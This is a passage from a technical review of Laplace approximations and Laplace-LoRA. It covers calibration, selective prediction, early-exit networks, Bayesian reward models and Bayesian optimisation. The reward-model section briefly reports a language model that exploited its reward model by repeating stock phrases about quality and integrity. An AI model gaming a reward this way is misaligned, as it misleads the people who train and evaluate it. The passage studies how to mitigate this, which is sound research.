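They consider collecting a validation set and scaling the temperature more straightforward than Bayesian adaptation for someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier. They found Bayesian methods most useful when the base model knows little about the subject and there are few training examples.

### Why Laplace-LoRA can become underconfident

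Laplace-LoRA's failure on ARC-Challenge became worse as the Qwen3 models grew:

| Model size | ECE: fine-tuned | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Accuracy with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36.3% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 58.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 20.0% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 77.1% |
| 4 billion | 10.0% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 85.5% |
| 8 billion | 7.9% | 2.8% | 42.9% | 87.9% |
| 14 billion | 5.7% | 1.9% | 45.7% | 90.1% |

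These large errors must come from underconfidence. A model that is right 87.9 per cent of the time can be overconfident by at most 12.1 points on average, so overconfidence can't explain an ECE of 42.9 per cent. If every group of predictions was underconfident, the model's average confidence was only 45 per cent. Yang and colleagues' own results included an early sign of this on Mistral-7B, a stronger model than Llama2-7B. Laplace-LoRA raised its ECE on ARC-Easy from 8.5 to 21.6 per cent, with accuracy at 89.4 per cent.

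The choice of λ is a plausible cause. A model that has memorised its training questions gives the correct answers probabilities close to 1, so the Fisher curvature is close to zero. Maximising the marginal likelihood then gives a small λ, and the Gaussian becomes wider as the model fits its training data more completely. For example, with a squared norm of 100 and 100 directions that each have a curvature of 0.01, the earlier formula gives λ ≈ 0.095 and a variance of about 9.5 in each direction. If the curvature falls to 0.0001, λ falls to about 0.01 and the variance rises to about 100.

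This would explain why the damage depends on both the model and the dataset. Wide Gaussians push confidence towards a middling level, which suits a model that is right 60 or 70 per cent of the time but makes one that is right 90 per cent of the time underconfident. The number of passes through the training data is also consistent with this explanation. In 5,000 steps, the Gym's models were trained on each ARC-Challenge question about 18 times but on each OpenBookQA question only four times. On OpenBookQA, the 8-billion-weight model's ECE with Laplace-LoRA was 7.1 per cent.

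Yang and colleagues' diagonal version provides more direct evidence. Its ECE on BoolQ was 17.0 per cent when λ was chosen by marginal likelihood and 2.9 per cent when λ was chosen on validation data. Accuracy in the first case was 86.1 per cent, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 13.9 per cent, and at least part of the error was underconfidence. No experiment has yet varied only λ on the newer models, and the explanation applies only if the later studies chose λ by marginal likelihood, as the original method did. Choosing λ on held-out questions would be an easy test.

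### Memory for fitting and for predicting

Yang and colleagues report that Laplace-LoRA needs only 1 to 5 per cent more memory, while the Gym found that it needs far more than any other method. Both can be right because they measured different stages.

Fitting adds little overhead because fine-tuning already runs the model forwards and backwards and stores the activations of every layer. Collecting the K-FAC factors uses the same two passes and adds only the thin matrices. On Winogrande-small, memory rose from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes. Running time rose by 2 to 14 per cent, but Yang and colleagues collected the factors ten times, and a user needs to collect them only once.

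The Gym measured memory at prediction time. An ordinary prediction runs the model forwards and can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Laplace-LoRA must also backpropagate to find the gradient of each answer's logit. The gradients are fairly small, taking about 240 megabytes for four questions with four answers each and 3.8 million adapter weights. But backpropagation also needs the stored activations, so prediction loses much of its usual memory advantage over training. Methods that sample weights can run one sampled model after another, which takes longer but needs no more memory than a single model.

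In the ScalaBL study, Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics card when applied to a 32-billion-parameter model, even with 8-bit weights and one question at a time. Applying the Laplace approximation only to the output layer would avoid backpropagating through the rest of the model.

Open-ended text would be harder still, because every word of a written answer involves choosing among tens of thousands of tokens, while a multiple-choice question needs a gradient for each of only two or four logits. Samplawski and colleagues note that their 2025 study, like the earlier work on Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, tested only multiple-choice questions.

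### Active learning

Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to decide which examples people should label next. The Gym's version starts with ten labelled examples. In each round, it trains a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scores 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled examples and adds the ten highest-scoring ones to the training set.

For the Bayesian methods, the score measures disagreement between sampled models. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one sampled model gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693, and each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the score is 0.368. If both models give 0.5, the score is zero. A label would help settle the disagreement in the first case, but in the second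 the question may have no clear answer.

Samplawski and colleagues ran this test on a task in which a vision model matches plotted curves to formulas. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning, and ScalaBL did especially well. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly because the training sets were small, but they did not test this.

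An accurate estimate might not help much either. Ten questions with four answers each can constrain at most 30 directions, out of millions of adapter weights. Training for 1,000 steps with four examples each repeats every question about 400 times, so even those directions may have almost no curvature. The logit covariance would then be close to its value under the prior alone, where the variance of each logit is the squared norm of its gradient divided by λ. The scores would mostly reflect how sensitive the model's answers are to its weights, and would contain little information about which questions resemble the training questions.

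## Abstaining and deciding under unequal costs

A classifier that can abstain can pass hard cases to a person or a slower model. In selective prediction, the classifier answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. A Laplace approximation changes the confidence of each input separately, so it can affect both how inputs rank by confidence and how many reach the threshold.

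### Measuring selective prediction

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. The usual summary is the area under this curve (AURC), which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines for $N$ examples as

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident predictions. Lower values are better. Take five predictions, sorted from most to least confident:

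| Predictions answered | Latest prediction | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.33 |
| 4 | Right | 0.25 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.40 |

The AURC is 0.197, the average of the last column. Confident errors add the most to it because they are counted at nearly every level of coverage. With five predictions, an error on the most confident one adds 11 times as much to the AURC as an error on the least confident one.

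No ranking could reduce this AURC to zero, because two of the five answers are wrong. The best ranking puts both errors last and has an AURC of 0.13. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) subtracts this minimum and calls the remainder the excess AURC, which is 0.067 here. The subtraction matters when comparing models of different accuracy. For a classifier with an error rate of 29 per cent, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.048.

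The error-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the correct prediction has higher confidence in five of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent. This differs from the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, because a network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one wrongly.

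### A threshold set by costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, abstaining costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected cost is $10(1-p)$, which is lower than the cost of abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.9. In general, the threshold for answering is one minus the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error.

The rule separates the two inputs from the earlier probit calculation, which have the same MAP logit of 4 but logit variances of 1 and 16:

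| Input | MAP confidence | Expected cost of answering | Laplace confidence | Expected cost of answering | Decision with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.982 | 0.18 | 0.967 | 0.33 | Answer |
| Unusual | 0.982 | 0.18 | 0.815 | 1.85 | Abstain |

The MAP network would answer both. The benefit of abstaining depends on the variance being right. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.815, answering 100 inputs like the unusual one would cost 185 on average, while abstaining on them would cost 100, which is 85 less. If the true chance is the MAP network's 0.982, answering would cost only 18 on average, so abstaining would cost 82 more.

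The prior precision λ can determine whether the system answers or abstains. At a MAP logit of 4, the probit formula gives a confidence below 0.9 once the logit variance exceeds 5.9. When the data constrain none of the relevant directions, both inputs' variances are inversely proportional to λ. A λ three times too large would then reduce the unusual input's variance from 16 to 5.3, and the system would answer it. A λ six times too small would raise the familiar input's variance from 1 to 6, and the system would decline it. In both cases the familiar input still has the higher confidence, so a measure based only on ranking would not reveal the mistake.

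Costs can also depend on the kind of error. Suppose that in a screening programme, missing a disease costs 50, a false alarm costs 5 and referring the patient to a doctor costs 1. If the probability of disease is $q$, reporting "healthy" has an expected cost of $50q$ and reporting "disease" has an expected cost of $5(1-q)$, so referral has the lowest expected cost when $q$ is between 0.02 and 0.8. If "healthy" is the predicted class for both inputs in the table, the MAP network gives each a disease probability of 0.018 and reports both as healthy. The Laplace approximation gives 0.033 and 0.185, so the system refers both. Small errors matter when the threshold is this close to zero, and the probit formula's error of about 0.005 is a quarter of the threshold.

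### Calibration and ranking

A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still rank its predictions well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that make identical predictions. The chance $p$ that a prediction is correct is spread evenly across predictions between 0 and 1. The first model reports $p$ as its confidence, and the second reports $0.9+0.1p$. Their ECEs are 2 and 45 per cent, but both have an error-detection AUROC of 0.82 because they rank the predictions in the same order.

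The difference affects decisions made with the cost rule. With the threshold at 0.9, the first model answers only the tenth of inputs for which $p$ is above 0.9, and the average cost is 0.95 per input. The second model's confidence is always at least 0.9, so it answers every input, at an average cost of 5. Raising the second model's threshold to 0.99 would give the same decisions as the first model.

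A user with enough labelled held-out data can choose the threshold that gives the lowest cost without calibrating the model. Calibration is more useful when the costs change or differ from case to case, because the user can then calculate each threshold from the costs.

In a two-class task, temperature scaling can't change the risk-coverage curve, since dividing every logit by the same number preserves the order of the confidences. With more classes it can, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out. For example, take one input with logits of 10, 8 and 0 and another with logits of 3, 0 and 0:

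| Temperature | Confidence, logits 10, 8, 0 | Confidence, logits 3, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

At the higher temperature, two competing classes reduce confidence more than one close competitor does. Rabanser and Papernot describe the resulting improvements in selection as small.

A Laplace approximation can change how inputs rank by confidence, even with two classes. An input with a logit of 3 and a variance of 1 has a MAP confidence of 0.953, below the unusual input's 0.982. The probit formula lowers these confidences to 0.927 and 0.815 respectively, which reverses the order. The new order improves selection only if the unusual input is more likely to be misclassified, and otherwise makes it worse.

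### Maximum probability, entropy and mutual information

Sampling from a Laplace posterior produces several probability vectors for each input, which one must reduce to a single score. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares 14 ways to do this. Three especially common scores are the largest entry of the average vector, the entropy of that average, and the mutual information, which measures disagreement between samples and was also used in the active-learning test.

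If all errors cost the same and the probabilities are accurate, the maximum probability is the right score for deciding when to abstain, because it equals the chance that the answer is correct. Entropy gives the same ranking with two classes but may not with more. For example, average probabilities of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 have an entropy of 0.89, while 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67. A system using entropy would answer the second input before the first, although its answer to the second is less likely to be correct.

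Mutual information can be a much worse guide. Take two inputs with two classes and two sampled networks:

| Probabilities of the first class | Maximum of the average | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Ranking inputs by mutual information would treat a coin toss as the safest to predict, because the posterior samples all give it the same probabilities. A user who wants to avoid errors also needs to know how noisy the outcome is.

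The scores overlap more in practice than these examples suggest. Mucsányi and colleagues split the entropy of the average prediction into the mutual information, which should represent uncertainty about the weights, and the average entropy of the samples, which should represent noise in the data. On ImageNet, the two parts had rank correlations of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including last-layer Laplace. Even for detecting corrupted images, where disagreement between samples should help most, the average entropy almost always did better than the mutual information.

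### Better calibration without better selection

The ImageNet benchmark also tested whether Laplace approximations help detect errors. Mucsányi and colleagues fitted a last-layer K-FAC approximation to a ResNet-50, choosing the prior variance on validation data, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Laplace and temperature scaling both greatly reduced ECE, but neither improved on the ordinary network's error-detection AUROC, and most of the other methods were within 0.014 of it.

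The area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which plots accuracy instead of the risk-coverage curve's error rate, was also similar for nearly every method. Mucsányi and colleagues call this task saturated. The comparison favored methods that produce samples, because it used whichever of the 14 scores worked best for each method and task.

Bernhardt and colleagues found a similar result for medical images. They compared nine confidence scores, including last-layer K-FAC Laplace, on six datasets ranging from microscope slides to chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and no score consistently beat the ordinary softmax confidence. They used the same network architecture and regularisation for every score where possible, so that a more accurate network wouldn't be mistaken for a better score. When they repeated the main comparison with two more architectures, Laplace again did not consistently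 beat softmax.

The softmax baseline was useful for detecting errors, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. It was still far from safe, because on most datasets a threshold that accepted 80 per cent of the correct predictions also accepted a large share of the errors.

Two wider benchmarks, mostly of other confidence scores, also found the baseline hard to beat. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) found that no published method had a better AURC than the maximum softmax probability across a realistic range of failures. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) found the same for biomedical images. Averaging over random dropout patterns improved the softmax score there, but substantial rates of undetected error remained in three of the four tasks.

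Evidence from language models is more limited. In *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, Di Sipio (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small 2018 language model, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonsenseQA. He cut the options for each question from five to three, which raises the accuracy of random guessing from 20 to 33 per cent. He then fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation using the empirical Fisher and averaged the predictions of about 30 sampled models.

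As coverage fell, accuracy rose for both the MAP model and the Laplace version, and the Laplace version was consistently slightly more accurate. Calibration hardly changed. Di Sipio presents the results only as curves, without numbers or error bars, so the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

The paper is also unclear about what he fitted. The abstract and introduction describe a posterior that includes the LoRA adapters, but the method section restricts it to the final classification layer. That section also describes averaging the squared gradients over the dataset, and mentions neither a prior nor multiplying by the number of examples. Taken literally, this would make the Gaussian far too wide, which should have damaged the predictions. But the curves are very close to the MAP model's, so the code probably included some scaling that the paper leaves out.

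### Abstaining when the data shift

The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues doesn't show an advantage for Laplace approximations under distribution shift, even though their ability to give unfamiliar inputs larger variances should help. The researchers corrupted ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, and accuracy fell to below 25 per cent at the highest level. The error-detection AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except one designed specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs, so the ordinary network also remained about as good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, error detection deteriorated along with accuracy. The methods ranked very differently on the two datasets in nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, so results on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to larger problems.

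The error rate among accepted predictions can rise when accuracy falls, even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a threshold always accepts 80 per cent of correct predictions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. At the ResNet-50's original accuracy of 78.5 per cent, 9 per cent of the accepted predictions are wrong, but this rises to 53 per cent if accuracy falls to 25 per cent. Someone who chose this threshold on ordinary images would then get nearly six times the error rate they expected.

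Rabanser and Papernot found that selection became worse under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. They did not test a Laplace approximation, but their analysis helps explain when one could improve selection.

### Why the ranking falls short

If a classifier's accuracy on all inputs is $a$, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to $a$, and $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. With an accuracy of 80 per cent, for example, the limit is 100 per cent at 80 per cent coverage and 89 per cent at 90 per cent coverage. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this limit and the accuracy the classifier actually achieves. Rabanser and Papernot bound it by the sum of five terms. The last column below applies their analysis to a Laplace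 approximation fitted after training:

| Source of the gap | Meaning | What a Laplace approximation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Some inputs have no certain answer | Nothing |
| Limits of the model | A better classifier would get these inputs right | Very little, since the trained weights stay the same |
| Ranking error | The classifier answers harder inputs before easier ones | The order, if the variance helps to predict errors |
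| Finite data | The test set gives a noisy estimate | Nothing |
| Imperfect training and shift | The network is not at its best, or the inputs have changed | The order of shifted inputs, if the variance rises on those it gets wrong |

Suppose a classifier receives four equally common kinds of input and is correct on them with probability 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. At 50 per cent coverage, it should answer the first two kinds, for an accuracy of 0.925. If it answers the first and third instead, its accuracy is 0.825, so the ranking error is 0.10. The limit from the formula is 1, so the total gap is 0.175. The other 0.075 is due to uncertainty in the answers to even the easiest inputs.

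Any calibration method that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accuracy at 0.825, even if it reduces the ECE to zero. To improve selection, a method has to rank the second kind of input ahead of the third.

The five terms overlap, so their sum is an upper limit on the gap rather than an exact breakdown. If all the errors in the example come from label noise, the noise among the answered inputs is 0.175. Adding the ranking error gives 0.275, which is more than the gap.

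Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with three image classifiers of different sizes. Temperature scaling improved ECE but left the excess AURC largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks, which can change the order of the inputs, reduced the excess AURC most.

A Laplace approximation can also change how inputs are ranked by confidence, so its weak results on error detection are harder to explain than those of temperature scaling. One likely reason is that, in the last-layer K-FAC form, the logit covariances differ between inputs only by a scale factor, so the method acts much like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. If this factor hardly varies among ordinary test images, as expected after training on more than a million photographs, the ranking will hardly change. Many errors on such images also come from ambiguity or limits of the model, which the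 variance of the weights doesn't measure.

To check whether a better ranking is possible, one can train a small additional model to predict from the network's internal features whether each answer is correct. Rabanser and Papernot show that little ranking error remains if this model can't beat the network's own confidence. If it does better, the features contain information about errors that the confidence score doesn't reflect.

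### Stopping a network early

An early-exit network involves a similar choice between accepting an answer and doing more computation. It has classifiers at several depths, and it stops at the first one that is confident enough and outputs that classifier's answer. Overconfidence makes it stop too soon on hard images.

Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, fitted a last-layer K-FAC Laplace approximation to each exit of an image classifier. They chose a prior variance and a temperature for each exit by minimising NLL on validation data. They also averaged each exit's prediction with those of the earlier exits, giving more weight to later ones. The averaging adds almost no computation, because the network has already calculated the earlier predictions.

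Drawing samples at every exit could use up the computation saved by stopping early. With 1,000 classes and 50 samples, factorising a new covariance matrix for each image would take about 435 million operations per exit, plus some work that depends on the number of features. Because the K-FAC covariance has the same shape for every input, Meronen and colleagues factorise it once in advance and only rescale the result for each image. This cuts the 435 million operations to about 100,000.

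They trained small, medium and large networks on three datasets and averaged the results over a range of computing budgets. These are the results for the large networks:

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Laplace | Averaged exits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 75.4% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 17.8% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
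| ImageNet | ECE | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Caltech-256 | Accuracy | 64.9% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Caltech-256 | ECE | 16% | 4% | 6% | 9% |

Laplace alone improved calibration but lowered accuracy for all nine networks, by 0.04 to 0.5 percentage points. Most of the gain in accuracy came from averaging the exits. The improvement in calibration can't be attributed to the uncertain weights alone, because the temperature was tuned at the same time.

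In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Meronen and colleagues used the combined method only to decide when to stop computing, and took the answers from the original network. This separated the effect of better decisions from that of better predictions. Accuracy was higher than with the original stopping rule, so the new confidence scores led to better use of computation. The experiment doesn't show how much Laplace and averaging each contributed, because the decisions relied on both.

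Accurate confidence at each exit may also be the wrong target. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) argues that calibrating exits separately ignores what the later classifiers would achieve and how much computation they need. Suppose an error costs 10 and running the next part of the network costs 0.5:

| Image | Chance of a correct answer now | Chance after continuing | Reduction in expected error cost | Better choice |
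|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.2 | Stop |
| Hard but clear | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.5 | Continue |

A confidence threshold of 0.7 would lead to the opposite decision in both cases, even with perfect calibration. The paper proposes predicting directly whether a deeper exit would improve the answer enough to justify the computation.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

A reward model learns to score a language model's responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, it becomes more likely to find a bad response that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can cause the same problem. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an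 example in which a language model trained this way repeated phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The reward model scored the response at 7.1, while a larger model used as the standard scored it at −0.9.

Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to the reward model, which gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a variance $v$. They then subtracted a penalty, using either $r-k\sqrt v$ or $r-kv$, where $k$ sets the degree of caution. The two formulas can disagree. With $k=0.3$:

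| Response | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score with standard-deviation penalty | Score with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 2.85 | 2.93 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3.40 | 2.80 |

The variance penalty selects the safer response A, while the standard-deviation penalty still selects B.

Yang and colleagues simulated human preferences so that they would know the true quality of each response. They used a reward model with seven billion weights in place of human judges to label pairs of responses, and trained a smaller reward model, with 70 million weights, on these labels. They then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a language model of 1.4 billion weights, selected responses with the small reward model, and evaluated the selected responses with the large one.

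With the ordinary reward model, quality eventually fell as $n$ increased. The Laplace penalty reduced this decline considerably. An ensemble of reward models did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. The two kinds of penalty performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better when $n$ was smaller.

This is some of the clearest evidence that Laplace variances can improve a decision, because the penalty has an effect only if it changes which response is chosen. However, the study used only one small reward model and simulated judges, and it presents the results as curves rather than numbers. Its conclusion also mentions gains in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-$n$ sampling.

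Preference data determine only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every response's reward does not change the fit. Uncertainty about this common amount can inflate every variance without affecting which response is best. If it adds 96 to both variances in the example, the standard deviations become 9.8 and 10. The standard-deviation penalty then hardly distinguishes between A and B, although the difference between their variance penalties is unchanged.

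Yang and colleagues average the ensemble's rewards and treat the members' errors as independent. If three members each have a variance of 1, the average has a variance of 1/3, whether their rewards are 3, 3 and 3 or 0, 3 and 6. The formula therefore ignores disagreement between members, which may be the best sign that a response is unusual.

A cautious rule also can't protect against responses with high reward and wrongly low variance. Searching through 12,500 responses favours those cases, so a penalty that works for a small $n$ may fail for a larger one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites the Laplace method as a motivation but uses variational inference, so it doesn't test whether the 2024 result holds for other models.

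### Searching for the best input

Bayesian optimisation uses uncertainty in the opposite way. It looks for the input that maximises or minimises a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. A surrogate model predicts the function from the evaluations so far, and an acquisition rule chooses the next input. For maximisation, one such rule picks the input with the largest $f(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$, where $f$ is the prediction, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\beta$ is a positive constant. High uncertainty makes an input more attractive because trying it could reveal a better value.

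In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) compared linearised Laplace approximations with a standard Gaussian process, the usual surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. They minimised two test functions of two variables and one of 784 variables, which measures how far an image is from a particular handwritten digit. They started each search with 20 random inputs and chose later inputs by expected improvement, a rule that weighs both the chance and the size of a better result.

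Laplace matched or beat the Gaussian process on all three tasks. On the image task, the Gaussian process did no better than random search, while the Laplace version found good images within a few steps. A convolutional network gave more consistent results than a fully connected one. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the results to the networks' predictive accuracy, so much of the advantage probably came from better predictions rather than from the variances. The experiment didn't include a network without Laplace uncertainty, which would have separated the two effects.

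Choosing each new input took longer with Laplace, because the search has to backpropagate through the network and its derivatives. But the Gaussian process could run out of memory after about 800 steps, while Laplace could process the data in batches. Fitting the approximation after training worked about as well as adjusting it during training and took less computation. A 2022 master's thesis by Michael Aerni, cited in the paper, reached the same conclusion.

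All three tasks restricted the search to a bounded region. Without bounds, a ReLU network can send the search ever further from the data. Far away along a given direction, both the prediction and its standard deviation change in proportion to the distance $d$. Suppose the prediction falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, the standard deviation rises by 0.3 and $\beta=2$. The acquisition rule then gives

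$$-0.5d+2\times0.3d=0.1d,$$

which keeps growing, although the network predicts that the results get steadily worse. The growing uncertainty that keeps a classifier's confidence below 1 makes distant inputs look promising here.

Kristiadi and colleagues recommend bounding the inputs and spreading the initial evaluations randomly across the permitted region, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also suggest other activation functions, or an acquisition rule that stays close to the existing data, though such a rule explores less. Yang and colleagues mention a 2024 follow-up, also led by Kristiadi, which found that Laplace-LoRA may help in searches for molecules.
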